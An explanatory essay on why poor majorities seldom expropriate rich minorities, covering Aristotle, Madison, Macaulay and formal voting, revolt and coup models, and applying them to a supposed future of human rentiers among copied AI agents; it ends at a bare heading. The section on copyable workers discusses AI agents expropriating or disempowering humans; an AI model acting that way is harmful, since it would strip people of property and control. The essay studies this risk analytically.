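# Redistributive pressure from poor majorities on rich minorities, and what it implies for human owners among AI agents

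## A poor majority, a rich minority and the question of property

In most societies a small part of the population owns most of the land, buildings and businesses. This puts the owners under pressure, because the poorer majority can vote to tax them, take their property by force, or back a ruler who promises to take it for them. These are all forms of redistribution, which means any transfer of income or assets from richer to poorer people by law or force. There has often been little redistribution, which is puzzling if the poor can outvote or overpower the rich.

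Political economists have studied that question with models, statistics and case histories. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have asked it about an imagined future in which humans are the rich minority and the poor majority consists of AI agents, programs that pursue goals and do paid work on their own. The humans would be rentiers, people who live on income from property (rent, interest, dividends) rather than from work. Two numbers describe any society of this kind. The owners' population share, δ, is the rich minority's fraction of the population, and the owners' income share, θ, is its fraction of all income. If a tenth of the people receive half the income, then δ = 0.1 and θ = 0.5, and the average owner has nine times the income of the average non-owner.

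### Aristotle, Madison and Macaulay

The worry is at least as old as Greek democracy. Aristotle observed in *Politics* that the poor have more power than the rich in a democracy because there are more of them, and that if justice is simply the will of the majority, the majority will confiscate the property of the wealthy minority. He objected that once the majority has divided everything, a new majority can divide the property of a new minority, and that if this continues it ruins the state. The same principle would also permit whatever a tyrant does, since a tyrant too only coerces others by superior power. Confiscation could also end with the poor losing power, as it did at Megara, where popular leaders drove out many of the rich to take their property, and the exiles grew numerous, returned, won a battle and set up an oligarchy. Yet Aristotle thought it was also dangerous to exclude the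 poor from government, because a state with many excluded poor "will necessarily be full of enemies". He had little faith in handouts, which he compared to water poured into a leaky cask, and preferred to save public revenue until it could buy a poor man a small farm or start him in a trade.

James Madison, later the fourth US president, faced the same problem while defending the proposed US Constitution. *The Federalist 10* (1787) calls unequal property the most common and durable source of factions, meaning groups of citizens whose shared interest runs against the rights of others or the good of the whole. A majority can outvote a minority faction, but voting doesn't stop a majority faction. Taxes tempt a majority faction most, since every shilling it loads onto the smaller number is a shilling saved. Madison relied on the size of the republic to restrain such a majority, because he thought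 conscience weakens as the number of people acting together grows. A large republic contains more kinds of interest, so a majority with a single motive is less likely to form, and if one does form, its members will find it harder to discover their strength and act together. A rage "for an equal division of property" might then take hold in one county without spreading across the Union. Madison was less sure about the long run. His *Note on the debate of August 7, 1787 in the Constitutional Convention* considers letting only property holders vote for one of the two legislative chambers, and remarks that the United States had not yet reached the class conflict natural to "countries fully peopled".

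The British historian and politician Thomas Babington Macaulay put the argument most bluntly in May 1842, when the House of Commons debated whether to hear the Chartists, a working-class movement that demanded the vote for all adult men. In *Opposition to universal suffrage* (1842), he supported or was willing to bargain over most of the six points in the People's Charter, but held that universal suffrage was incompatible with property and therefore with civilisation. His evidence was the Chartists' petition. It complained of heavy taxes to pay interest on a national debt of £800 million, run up by men the people had never authorised, and of "monopolies" of land, machinery and transport. Macaulay read the first complaint as a plan to default on the debt and the second as a plan to confiscate all the land, machinery and transport. Like Aristotle, he expected the confiscation to continue, because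 the new owners' only title would be recent robbery and they could not complain of being robbed in turn. The best outcome he could imagine was a military despotism. The House refused to hear the petitioners by 287 votes to 49.

Macaulay feared hungry voters more than voters as such. In a speech on the Reform Bill of 1831, parts of which The Independent reprints, he said that steady work, high wages and cheap food would remove the principal objections to universal suffrage, and that it did no very frightful harm in the United States. In *A Letter From Lord Macaulay* (1857), he argued to an American correspondent that this would not last, because American wages were kept up by empty land. Once New England was as crowded as old England, wages would fall, and a multitude that had eaten only half a breakfast would elect a legislature, with the rich "absolutely at its mercy". His prediction therefore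 depends on low wages.

According to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, John Arthur Roebuck, the member for Bath, replied to the 1842 speech that the landowners in the House had already used their own votes to keep up the price of grain, and that he saw no difference in principle between that and a minimum wage. He said that educated workmen were not against property, and that respect for the law kept the people quiet, since the government had nothing like the force to hold them down if they all rose together. Roebuck's forecast was better than the speech's, since Britain gave the vote to nearly all men in 1918 and no general confiscation followed. His explanation is less satisfying, because it leaves open why poor people should respect laws that protect other people's wealth, which is a large part of what needs explaining.

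### How the pressure works and where it can end

One channel for redistribution is the ballot, since a majority that can vote can legislate for itself. The simplest models of how it does so focus on the median voter, who has half the electorate on each side of the issue. *The Median Voter Model* (Congleton, 2002) gives the example of three people choosing where to have lunch. Al wants to spend $5, Bob $10 and Charlie $20, and each prefers whatever comes closest to his own figure. Bob's $10 beats $5 because Charlie votes with him, and it beats $20 because Al does. Where most voters are poor, the median voter is poor, and economists can use that voter's income to predict how high a tax will be. But when a vote settles several things at once, Congleton notes, there may be no median voter, and majorities can keep replacing one choice with another without ever settling. Aristotle's endless redivision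 has this form, because however one majority shares out the spoils, some other majority would gain by sharing them differently.

People without the vote can revolt. The cost of revolt, μ, is the fraction of the economy's output or wealth destroyed if the poor seize power by force. Whether the poor would gain from a revolt depends on how μ compares with what the owners have. Owners who fear a revolt can make concessions first. Macaulay himself argued this way for the Reform Bill, which gave some more people the vote: "we must admit those whom it may be safe to admit", so as to keep out the rest.

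A single ruler can also seize property in the name of the poor. According to Aristotle, most of the early Greek tyrants began as demagogues who won the people's confidence by professing hatred of the wealthy. Theagenes of Megara, for example, won it by slaughtering rich men's cattle. Macaulay's despot, by contrast, arrives after the plunder and protects what is left. A strongman may therefore take owners' property or protect it, and it is not obvious in advance which he will do.

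Owners may keep everything, pay more tax, sell under compulsion or lose the property outright. A buyout, or compensated reform, ends or transfers an owner's claim in return for payment. Expropriation takes property for less than its market value, or for nothing. These categories overlap in practice, because a tax can reduce an owner's wealth as much as expropriation does. Suppose a piece of land yields a rent of 100 a year and buyers want a return of 5 percent. It sells for 100 / 0.05 = 2,000. If the government puts a permanent tax of 80 percent on the rent, the owner keeps 20 a year and the land sells for only 400. The owner still has the deed, but is as badly off as a neighbour whose land the state took for 400. Aristotle noticed that demagogues who wanted to hurt the rich either divided their property or cut their incomes by making them pay for public services.

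A buyout can also be partly a confiscation. If the state pays the full 2,000 in perpetual bonds at 2 percent, the bonds bring in 40 a year and are worth only 800 when the market interest rate is 5 percent. The owner has nominally been compensated in full but has received 40 percent of the property's value. The share of market value that owners received is therefore a much better measure of a reform than the label the government gave it.

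A bargain that suits both sides may still fall through if one side cannot bind itself to keep its promise once power has shifted. Economists call this a commitment problem. The rich can promise higher taxes next year to stop a revolt today, and then not pay them. The poor can promise to stop after one confiscation and then confiscate again, as Macaulay would have expected.

### Workers that can be copied

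The AI version of the problem starts from the fact that a good software worker takes a great deal of effort to train but very little to copy. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson works out the consequences for brain emulations, or "ems", which are computer models of particular scanned human brains. He writes that an em trained for a job can be copied a million times. As long as a copy earns more than it costs to run, somebody gains by making another, and each new copy pushes wages down a little. Wages stop falling at subsistence, which for a human worker means just enough income to stay alive and for an AI agent means just enough to pay for its hardware and energy.

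Population growth that continues until wages fall to subsistence is called Malthusian, after the economist Thomas Malthus. Humans have mostly escaped it in modern times, but Bostrom (2009) doubts the escape would last if conditions stayed as they are, because groups with very high birth rates keep growing. His example is the Hutterites, a Christian sect whose women averaged nine children. Software would need very little time to multiply as much as the Hutterites do over generations.

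Hanson told Klein (2016), in *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, that all humans would quickly have to retire, but that "collectively, humans are rich and get richer fast". In his scenario, the ems crowd into a few dense cities and typically run at a thousand times human speed, for wages that barely cover their existence. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, describes a less comfortable position for humans, who are vastly outnumbered, hold most of the wealth and contribute nothing. He calls them "true rentiers".

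In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a bleaker conclusion from similar assumptions. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading group's summary of part of the book, lists them as cheap substitutes for human labour that arrive quickly, little regulation and strong protection of property. Human wages then fall to the price of the substitute, perhaps below subsistence. Capital earns all the income, so humans who own some become very wealthy and the rest depend on charity or redistribution. But if every newcomer, human or machine, draws on a common pool of resources, population grows until the pool runs short. *Superintelligence 18* quotes a passage from the book in which most humans might end up as "idle rentiers who eke out a marginal living on their savings", too poor for the medicines and pleasures that their world could make. The reading group's summariser thinks this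 unlikely, arguing that people with some investments will do well unless others take too much of their property or they themselves multiply too fast.

The two pictures are closer than they look. Hanson's word was "collectively", and a group can be rich in total while many of its members are poor. He also advises everyone to have assets or insurance in place beforehand. The difference still matters for expropriation, because a majority could take much less from a minority of poor rentiers.

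The old question arises in this setting only if several conditions hold. First, there must be many separate agents with lasting interests of their own. Hanson expects most ems to be short-lived "spurs" that end or retire after a few hours. A worker that ends tonight gains nothing from land reform next year unless it cares what happens to its fellow copies, though it might care a good deal. Hanson also expects most ems to be copies of the best few hundred humans. Madison's remedy relied on people having varied interests and on strangers finding it hard to coordinate, but copies of a few hundred people would probably have less varied interests and coordinate more easily.

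Property law must also survive the transition, at least long enough for there to be something to redistribute. Hanson hopes that ems will hesitate to expropriate humans if the two groups share legal and financial systems and keep up social ties. Guive Assadi argues similarly in AXRP's *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, that AIs with property of their own would not steal from humans or kill them, because doing so would undermine a system extremely valuable to the AIs. Caplan objected, in an exchange that Econlib (2016) published, that ems live so fast that small risks add up. If each em generation has a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humanity, and about a hundred generations pass in one human year, the chance for the year is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 40 percent. Hanson replied that he had promised less than Caplan thought, since the em era might last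 only a year or two and he could say little about what came after. This doesn't answer the objection, because the 40 percent applies to the first year. A better answer might be that the risks are not independent across generations. If the institutions that restrain one generation also restrain the next, the danger grows more slowly than Caplan's figure implies, though nobody knows how much more slowly.

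Finally, humans must keep a large share of the wealth, and they could lose it even if no majority takes it. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues this by comparing humans to the landowning aristocracies that lived as rentiers and dominated politics before the Industrial Revolution. It claims that in a competitive AI economy, humans' position would not be secure by default, even if they owned all the capital at the start and the rule of law held throughout.

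As of December 2026, no legal system is known to let an AI system vote or own property in its own name. If one did give AI agents votes, copying them would create more voters, a prospect that Carl Shulman and Bostrom have examined as a digital supermajority. A commenter on *Superintelligence 17* wrote that many people think everyone should have a vote, almost everyone should be free to reproduce and nobody should be able to buy an election, and that it will be hard to keep all three principles once minds can spend money to multiply. Aristotle considered weighting votes by property, so that the side with more property in total wins. If six rich and five poor men favour a measure that four rich and fifteen poor men oppose, and each rich man counts double, the measure fails by 23 to 17. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 18*, another commenter proposed one vote for each lineage, meaning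 an original and all its copies. Others answered that copies diverge until some want to leave, and that almost any voting rule looks workable if one assumes a power strong enough to enforce it.

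## Models of majority voting on taxes

The standard economic explanation for why a poor majority doesn't tax the rich at 100 percent is that people who keep none of their income stop earning it, which would leave very little to share. Economists have used this idea to build models that predict the exact rate a majority will choose. Most of these models rely on the median voter theorem.

### The median voter theorem

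The theorem applies to choices along a single line, such as a tax rate between 0 and 100 percent. Suppose voters have single-peaked preferences, meaning that each has a favourite rate and likes other rates less the further they are from it in either direction. The median voter's favourite rate then beats every alternative, as Bob's $10 lunch did in Congleton's example. Two parties that care only about winning office will both offer that rate.

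There may be no policy that beats every alternative in a majority vote if voters decide several things at once, or if they can give the tax money to anyone they like. Modellers usually avoid this problem by assuming that everyone pays the same rate and receives the same payment. Voters then choose only the tax rate, and the rich cannot win over some of the poor by offering them larger payments.

The theorem also assumes that everyone votes. In practice richer people vote more, as Larcinese points out in *The Political Economy of Public Policy*, so the median voter on election day is richer than the median citizen and wants a lower tax. This matters most where incomes rise gradually from poor to rich, and would do much less to protect a small, distinct class of owners. If owners are a tenth of the population and all of them vote, they outnumber the other voters only if turnout among everyone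 else is below about 11 percent.

### A flat tax and an equal payment

In 1975 Thomas Romer studied when voters have single-peaked preferences over a flat income tax. Kevin Roberts showed in 1977 that a majority vote can settle on a tax rate without such preferences if the tax never changes the order of incomes, so that someone who earns more than a neighbour at one tax rate earns more at every rate. Poorer voters then want higher taxes than richer voters do, and the rate preferred by the voter with the median income wins.

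Romer and Roberts both took the size of the government's budget as given. Meltzer and Richard (1981), in *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government*, let the voters choose it. Everyone in their model pays the same fraction t of earnings, and the government divides the revenue equally. People differ in how much they can produce in an hour, and they choose how many hours to work. A higher tax makes work less rewarding and the payment makes it less necessary, so people work less and some stop altogether. Voters foresee all of this. The decisive voter, with income y_d, therefore raises the tax until

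y_d = ȳ + t × (dȳ/dt),

where ȳ is average income and dȳ/dt, a negative number, is how fast it falls as the tax rises. The left side is what a little more tax costs this voter, and the right side is what it adds to the payment.

A voter of average productivity gains nothing from the scheme and votes for no tax. A voter who doesn't work wants whatever rate raises the most money, which is still below 100 percent. The median voter is usually in between, because a few very high incomes pull the mean above the median. If we ignore the effect of the payment itself on work, Meltzer and Richard's solution simplifies to

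t = (m − 1) / (m − 1 + mη).

Here m is mean income divided by the decisive voter's income, and η is the percentage by which average income rises when people keep 1 percent more of what they earn. With m = 1.2 and η = 0.25, the tax is 40 percent. If people respond twice as strongly, so that η = 0.5, the tax drops to 25 percent.

Giving poorer people the vote moves the decisive voter down the income scale and raises the tax. Meltzer and Richard thought this explained much of the growth of government in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, though statistical tests have given mixed results. They also noticed that nearly everyone would prefer a rate other than the one that wins, so most people may criticize a tax even when it is stable.

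The Meltzer-Richard model has no capital or saving, which is a serious limitation here. Its rich people are productive workers, not rentiers. Meltzer and Richard remark that a pensioner with a large property income would vote to tax wages but not property.

### The rate that a poor majority chooses

Acemoglu and Robinson (2012), in *Democratic Politics*, use a simpler version with only two groups. The rich have population share δ and income share θ, and each member of the poor majority has

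y_poor = (1 − θ)ȳ / (1 − δ).

A tax at rate τ would raise τȳ per person if nobody reacted. But people do react, and the reaction, together with the cost of collection, wastes an amount C(τ)ȳ. Everyone therefore receives (τ − C(τ))ȳ, and a poor voter ends up with

(1 − τ) × y_poor + (τ − C(τ)) × ȳ.

Raising the tax slightly costs this voter y_poor and brings in (1 − C′(τ))ȳ, where C′(τ) is the extra waste caused by the last bit of tax. The voter's favourite rate makes the two equal:

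y_poor = (1 − C′(τ)) × ȳ.

Dividing both sides by ȳ and substituting for y_poor gives (1 − θ)/(1 − δ) = 1 − C′(τ), and rearranging gives

C′(τ) = (θ − δ)/(1 − δ).

The right side is the proportion by which a poor voter's income falls short of the average. All poor voters have the same income and want the same rate, so that rate wins.

Suppose that a tenth of the people receive half the income and that average income is $36,000. Each poor person then earns $20,000 and each rich person $180,000. Let the waste be C = τ²/2, so that doubling the tax quadruples the waste. Then C′(τ) = τ, and the poor choose a rate of 0.4/0.9, or about 44 percent. A poor person keeps $11,111 of earnings and receives a payment of $12,444, for a total of $23,556. A rich person is left with $112,444. More than half of what the rich lose is wasted. At a tax of 100 percent, half of all income would disappear and everyone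 would get $18,000, so the poor would be worse off than with no tax.

The rate depends heavily on how easily the tax base shrinks. Write the waste as C = kτ²/2, where k is larger if people can more easily avoid the tax by working less, investing less or leaving. The poor then want a rate of (θ − δ)/(k(1 − δ)), up to a maximum of 100 percent. With owners still a tenth of the population, the rates are:

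| Owners' income share (θ) | Base shrinks little (k = 0.5) | Middle case (k = 1) | Base shrinks easily (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 44% | 22% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 44% | 22% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 67% | 33% |

A very unequal society whose rich can easily escape may thus have lower taxes than a more equal one whose rich cannot.

These figures assume that the rich get the same payment as everyone else. If only the poor receive payments, Acemoglu and Robinson's condition becomes C′(τ) = θ, which raises the tax rate in the main example from 44 to 50 percent. The difference almost disappears when the rich are a tiny fraction of the population, as human owners might be among AI voters, because including them in the payments then uses little of the revenue.

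The figures also assume that the rich have no influence beyond their votes. Acemoglu and Robinson model lobbying and similar influence by assuming that politicians maximise a weighted sum of everyone's income. If each rich person has a third of the weight of each poor person, the 44 percent tax rate falls to 29 percent. With equal weights it falls to zero, because politicians then maximise total income and any tax wastes some of it.

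### Land and other assets that cannot leave

Larcinese's lecture notes use a very small model to show why voters tax fixed assets heavily. The poor own nothing and choose a tax rate t. The rich then choose how much to invest, at a cost that rises with the square of the amount. They invest 1 − t, so the tax raises t(1 − t), which is largest when t is 50 percent. If the rich also have an income γ that they receive whatever they do, revenue becomes t(1 − t + γ). The best rate for the poor is then (1 + γ)/2, which is 80 percent when γ is 0.6 and 100 percent when γ is 1. Larcinese uses γ to measure inequality, but it behaves just like the rent of land. If the whole tax base is fixed, the rate is always 100 percent, an outcome Larcinese calls "slavery of the rich" and credits to Foley in 1967.

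In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, voters tax land and capital at separate rates. The poor own neither, so they raise each tax to the rate that brings in the most money. That rate is higher for land because taxing land causes less waste. Taxes can lead people to work less, build less or move capital abroad, but a land tax doesn't reduce the amount of land. For example, if the rates are 80 percent for land and 50 percent for capital, owners who get half their income from land and the rest from capital pay 65 percent overall, and those who get a fifth from land and the rest from capital pay 56 percent.

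Acemoglu and Robinson argue that outright seizure follows the same pattern. A government can divide a large estate among the people who farm it with little loss of output, and perhaps a gain. But a factory depends on know-how and business relationships that the new owners may not be able to take over, so landowners have more to fear from democracy than industrialists do.

This contrast is weaker than it looks, because a finished factory is also fixed in place. A majority that seized it might lose some output at once, but much of the damage would come later, because nobody would want to build another.

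### Protecting future investment

Economists use investment models to study whether voters care about that later damage. *A Distributional Theory of Government Growth* (Strulik, 2004) adds the capital that Meltzer and Richard left out. Capitalists save and invest, workers spend everything they receive, and the median voter is a worker. New capital makes workers more productive and raises their wages, so a tax that discourages saving reduces both the median voter's future wages and future tax revenue. While capital is scarce, each addition raises wages a lot, so even a poor majority keeps taxes low. Taxes rise once capital is plentiful and more of it would add little.

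Under Strulik's formulas for a fully developed economy and his standard parameter values, a voter with average wages wants a total tax of about 29 percent, of which 9 points pay for infrastructure that makes production more efficient. A voter with three-quarters of the average wage wants about 51 percent. A voter with no wages pays no tax, but still wants to limit it to about 74 percent to protect future revenue. Impatience raises these rates slightly. If everyone discounts the future at 10 percent a year instead of 2, the voter with no wages wants about 80 percent.

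Voters' restraint depends on owners being able to respond by saving less. It also depends on voters being unable to take the capital itself, since in Strulik's model they can tax only income. A majority that could confiscate existing machines once, and convince everyone that it would never do so again, would have much less reason to hold back. But because of the commitment problem, owners would have little reason to believe such a promise.

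### When a second issue splits the poor

In all these models the poor vote on money alone. Iversen and Goplerud (2018) observe in *Redistribution Without a Median Voter* that most work on redistribution in democracies still starts from a single dimension of conflict. *Why the poor do not expropriate the rich* (Roemer 1998) adds a second issue, such as religion. In its model, a Labour party represents poor voters and a Christian Democratic party represents rich ones. If taxes are the only issue and cause no waste, Labour proposes a rate of 100 percent. As religion becomes more important to voters, Labour's proposed rate can fall, possibly to zero, even if a majority's ideal rate is 100 percent.

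This could happen, for example, in an electorate of 60 poor voters, 36 secular and 24 religious, and 40 rich voters, 16 secular and 24 religious. If the religious poor vote Christian Democrat whatever the tax, Labour has only 36 safe votes. It can win with 52 if it also attracts the secular rich, but to do that it may have to propose a tax they can tolerate.

The argument requires that Labour be unable or unwilling to adopt the religious position itself, since otherwise it could win back the religious poor and keep the high tax. The voters the parties compete for must also be fairly rich. Roemer's result holds only if, loosely, people in the middle on religion have above-average incomes. And if the secular rich care so much about religion that they will vote Labour at any tax, Labour has no need to lower it. In a related model by Krasa and Polborn (2014), socially conservative swing voters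 want more government spending than socially liberal ones, and candidates aim for a weighted average of what the two groups want.

Some evidence suggests that the rich are more divided than the poor. According to a summary on the political science site Good Authority, De La O and Rodden found that moral issues push the religious poor to the right but push the secular rich to the left even more strongly. *Luxury goods*, by Benjamin Enke and co-authors, would explain this, because it assumes that people give more weight to values relative to money as their incomes rise. If that is right, a second issue is least likely to divide an extremely poor majority.

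Ethnic or religious identity can also change who receives the money. In another of Acemoglu and Robinson's models, the larger of two ethnic groups votes all transfers to itself. Suppose its poor members are 45 percent of the population and its rich members are 15 percent. The other 40 percent receive nothing and want no tax, so the decisive voter is a rich member of the larger group, even if most people in both groups are poor. This voter may still want some tax, because the other group pays part of it, but less than the larger group's poor members want.

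### Expecting to become rich

Poor people may also oppose redistribution because they, or their children, might be rich one day. According to the economist Arthur Okun, blue-collar workers protested against Senator George McGovern's plan for confiscatory estate taxes in 1972, apparently because they wanted some chance of great wealth to remain. Economists have often suspected that this involves wishful thinking, since most people can't end up above average if incomes stay as unequal as they are. Bénabou and Ok (2001), in *Social Mobility and the Demand for Redistribution*, showed that poor people can oppose redistribution for this reason without wishful thinking.

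The model requires children's expected income to rise with their parents' income, but at a diminishing rate. In one example, 33 percent of people earn $16,000, 44 percent earn $36,000 and 23 percent earn $91,000. The average is about $41,900, so 77 percent of people are below it. A child of middle earners has a 31.5 percent chance of reaching the top group, a 30 percent chance of staying in the middle and a 38.5 percent chance of falling to the bottom. That child's expected income is $45,625, which is above average because the minority who reach the top earn so much. So the middle and top groups, 67 percent of the population, would vote against equalising the next generation's incomes. Their forecasts are correct, even though 77 percent of that generation will again be below average.

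The tax has to last for this to affect anyone's vote. If voters could equalise incomes today and repeal the policy before their children grew up, the 77 percent would do so. Voters must also be willing to take risks, because redistribution insures them against their children's bad luck. Bénabou and Ok checked this using American data on how families moved between income groups from 1969 to 1976 and from 1979 to 1986. About 64 percent of people had below-average incomes at the start, but if people cared only about expected income, roughly half would oppose redistribution that took effect two decades later.

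Even modest risk aversion reverses that result. On the usual scale, 0 means indifference to risk and most estimates lie between 0.5 and 2. When Bénabou and Ok raised risk aversion from 0 to 0.5, the share of people who would gain from redistribution 21 years ahead rose from 49 to 81 percent in the 1969–1976 data. The increase was smaller, from 53 to 69 percent, when they averaged incomes over five years to reduce measurement error. They concluded that the wish for insurance probably outweighs the hope of getting rich.

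## Models of revolt, repression and concession

The voting models assume that the poor can vote and the rich accept the result. For most of history the poor could not vote, and they could put pressure on owners only by threatening disorder. In *Why Did The West Extend The Franchise?* (2000), Acemoglu and Robinson argued that Western elites gave the vote to people who would then tax them because they feared a revolution and could not calm the poor with money, since nobody could be sure the payments would continue. They added coups by the rich in *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2000) and built both ideas into a general theory in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) discussed this work in its explanation of that year's economics prize, which Acemoglu and Robinson shared with Simon Johnson.

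### When revolt pays

The basic model has two groups. A rich minority, with population share δ and income share θ, runs the government and sets taxes at zero. The poor can overthrow it. If they do, a fraction μ of all income disappears in the turmoil, the rich lose everything, and the poor divide what remains. Each poor person then has

(1 − μ)ȳ / (1 − δ),

where ȳ is average income before the revolt. Without a revolt, each has (1 − θ)ȳ / (1 − δ). The denominators are the same, so revolt beats the status quo when 1 − μ is greater than 1 − θ, or

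θ > μ.

The poor gain from a revolt if the owners' share of income is larger than the share the revolt would destroy, regardless of how many owners there are.

In the earlier example, where a tenth of the people receive half the income, a poor person has $20,000. A revolt that destroys 45 percent of income leaves each poor person with $22,000, and one that destroys 55 percent leaves $18,000.

Owners can afford to prevent the first kind of revolt. The most they can usefully offer is the 44 percent tax that the poor would choose for themselves. Each poor person would then get $23,556, compared with $22,000 after a revolt, and each owner would keep $112,444 instead of nothing, so both sides prefer the tax to a revolt.

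### Promises that lapse

The threat of revolt comes and goes. Strikes and uprisings are hard on the people who take part, and most movements fade. Acemoglu and Robinson tie the threat to recessions, when there is less output to lose. It can also follow a war. Many countries became democratic after wars, and Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this was because ordinary citizens made up the army and were powerful until they went home.

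In the book's version of the model with time, the threat is real in any year with probability q. In other years a revolt would destroy everything, so nobody tries it. The rich pay transfers in threatening years and stop in quiet ones. Suppose people value each year at a fraction β of the year before. Then a promise of transfers is worth only

1 − β(1 − q)

of what permanent transfers would be worth. This is the weight on the present year, 1 − β, when the poor are sure to receive the money, plus q times the weight on all later years, β.

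If β = 0.9 and the threat appears one year in five, the fraction is 0.28. The best transfer adds $3,556 to a poor person's income in the years when the rich pay it, but the promise is worth only 0.28 × $3,556, or $996 a year. That brings the poor person to $20,996, less than the $22,000 they would get from a revolt. The rich would pay more to keep their lives and businesses, but they cannot make the poor believe a promise to do so.

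Extending the franchise solves this problem by letting the poor set the tax. A poor majority will choose 44 percent in quiet years too, so democracy is worth the full $23,556. The franchise is therefore a commitment device, because the rich give up the power to change the tax later.

Extending the vote works as a concession only if it is harder to reverse than a tax cut. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that it is, partly because people build organisations around it. After Britain widened the electorate in 1867, the Conservatives and Liberals set up clubs and nationwide networks of organisers. These would have been worthless without elections, and they made elections easier to defend. Parliament had similarly secured its power after it deposed James II in 1688 with the help of a Dutch army. It could not call on the Dutch every time a king abused his power, so it took permanent control of taxes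 and borrowing.

The poor could also try to enforce the promise themselves, by staying quiet while the rich pay and revolting at the next opportunity if the payments stop. In the book's model, this threat makes some payments in quiet years believable, though not always enough. The punishment is weakened because rich people who have broken a promise can still offer the vote when the next threat comes, and the poor would accept it.

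### Four outcomes

Let G be the poor majority's total gain from its favourite tax, as a fraction of all income. In the example it is 0.089. Transfers can prevent a revolt if

μ ≥ θ − (1 − β(1 − q))G,

and democracy can prevent one if μ ≥ θ − G. If the rich cannot use force, the example works out as follows:

| Share of income a revolt would destroy (μ) | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | No threat and no concessions |
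| 47.5% to 50% | Transfers in threatening years |
| 41.1% to 47.5% | Franchise |
| Below 41.1% | Revolution |

In the bottom row, the poor would gain so much from taking everything that even the vote is not enough.

A better-organised poor majority doesn't always get the vote sooner. If the threat of revolt appeared in three years out of five instead of one, transfers would be enough to prevent any revolt that destroyed at least 44 percent of income. The threat of a revolt that destroyed 45 percent, which won the poor the vote in the earlier case, would now win only transfers, because the poor could make the rich pay fairly often. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest and best-organised workers' movement in Europe in the late nineteenth century, got a welfare state while still restricting democracy, whereas Britain and France extended the vote first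 and redistributed later.

The rich can also repress the poor, which destroys a fraction κ of everyone's income that year. Suppose a revolt would destroy 48 percent of income, so that transfers are enough to prevent it. In years when revolt is a threat, the rich then have to pay a tax of about 25 percent, which costs them 20 percent of their income. They will pay the tax if κ is above 20 percent, and otherwise repress the poor.

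Democracy costs the rich much more, 38 percent of their income every year. Repression costs them something only when there is a threat. They therefore prefer repression as long as κ is below 0.375 / 0.28 = 1.34, or 134 percent of a year's income. Since they cannot lose more than 100 percent, they would never grant the franchise in this example if repression were sure to work.

Repression doesn't always work. In 1989 the Chinese government crushed the protests in Tiananmen Square with tanks, but when the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu tried to use the army, it sided with the demonstrators. In one version of the book's model, repression fails with some probability and the rich then lose everything. In the example, if repression had an 18 percent chance of failing each time, the rich would do better to grant the franchise even if repression were free. The model's account of peaceful democratisation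 seems to depend at least as much on the rich doubting that repression will work as on its direct cost.

Concessions can encourage the revolt they are meant to prevent. If the poor don't know how strong the government is, they may take a transfer as a sign that it cannot repress them. According to Acemoglu and Robinson, rulers in this position may skip transfers and either repress the poor or give them the vote.

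Greater inequality strengthens the threat of revolt, but it also makes repression more attractive to the owners, because a poorer majority would vote for higher taxes. If a revolt would destroy 45 percent of income, there is no threat until the owners have more than 45 percent. Transfers are then enough to prevent revolt until the owners' share reaches about 47 percent, and extending the vote is enough up to about 58 percent. Above that, the owners must repress or lose everything. Democracy should therefore appear at middling levels of inequality. Acemoglu and Robinson offer Singapore as an example of a society too equal for much pressure, and El Salvador and apartheid South Africa as examples of societies so unequal that the elite chose force for decades.

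### Coups and unstable democracies

Once the poor have the vote, the commitment problem reverses. They might promise low taxes to owners who are planning a coup, but after the danger passes they will want to raise taxes again. Salvador Allende's government in Chile gave soldiers larger pay rises than civilians in equivalent grades, along with better benefits and new equipment, and the military still overthrew it in 1973.

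The simplest version of the book's coup model has a single period, in which voters keep a promise about taxes with some probability, say one half. In the running example, democracy costs the rich 38 percent of their income, so they will never mount a coup that costs them more. If a coup costs less, voters can offer to cut taxes. But even a promise of no tax at all saves the rich only 19 percent on average, because voters break it half the time. A coup that costs less than 19 percent will therefore happen whatever the voters offer. If a coup costs between 19 and 38 percent, democracy survives because voters hold taxes down. Acemoglu and Robinson cite research on El Salvador in the 1990s, where the parties that represented most citizens promised less redistribution because they feared a coup.

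These thresholds depend heavily on inequality. If the owners have 30 percent of total income instead of half, democracy costs them only 16 percent of their income, and few coups are worthwhile. If they have 70 percent, it costs them 60 percent. Very unequal societies may swing between regimes because both revolts and coups are tempting. Argentina introduced effective universal male suffrage in 1912, lost its democracy to a coup in 1930, restored it in 1946, and lost it again in 1955. Democracy returned in 1973, fell in 1976, and returned again in 1983.

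The poor accept a democracy they expect to lose because the rich also need a good moment to stage a coup, and that moment may be years away. In the meantime the poor tax as heavily as they like, which might explain why some Latin American governments were both very generous and short-lived. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 1999), an earlier version of the coup paper, notes that from 1970 to 1995 the growth of government transfers varied about five times as much in Latin America as in industrial countries. Over time, a country that keeps changing regimes may redistribute less than a more equal one with a stable democracy.

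Redistributing assets instead of income can make democracy more stable. A land reform is hard to undo, and once it has made people more equal, the majority votes for lower taxes and the rich have less reason to mount a coup. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that land and education reforms helped democracy last in Costa Rica after 1948 and Venezuela after 1958. But owners who expect a reform have a strong reason to mount a coup first, and Acemoglu and Robinson connect the coups in Guatemala in 1954, Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973 with fear of reform.

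The poor can also limit their own power. Suppose democracy gives each rich person a third of the influence of each poor person, which lowered the tax rate from 44 to 29 percent in the earlier lobbying example. Democracy then costs the rich 24 percent of their income instead of 38. A poor person's income falls only from $23,556 to $23,102, because a lower tax also wastes less, and the poor still do better than they would after a revolt that destroys 45 percent of income. Modest guarantees for owners could therefore prevent many coups at little cost to the majority.

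Chile and South Africa both made such bargains. General Augusto Pinochet gave up power in Chile after he lost a plebiscite, but under electoral rules that over-represented conservatives. In South Africa, the African National Congress accepted proportional representation for the 1994 election, although the old system might have given it enough seats to write the constitution alone. Like other promises, however, such guarantees can be broken. Robert Mugabe's government in Zimbabwe overrode most of the checks in the 1980 constitution, including those meant to protect the political power of whites.

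### Owners who can leave

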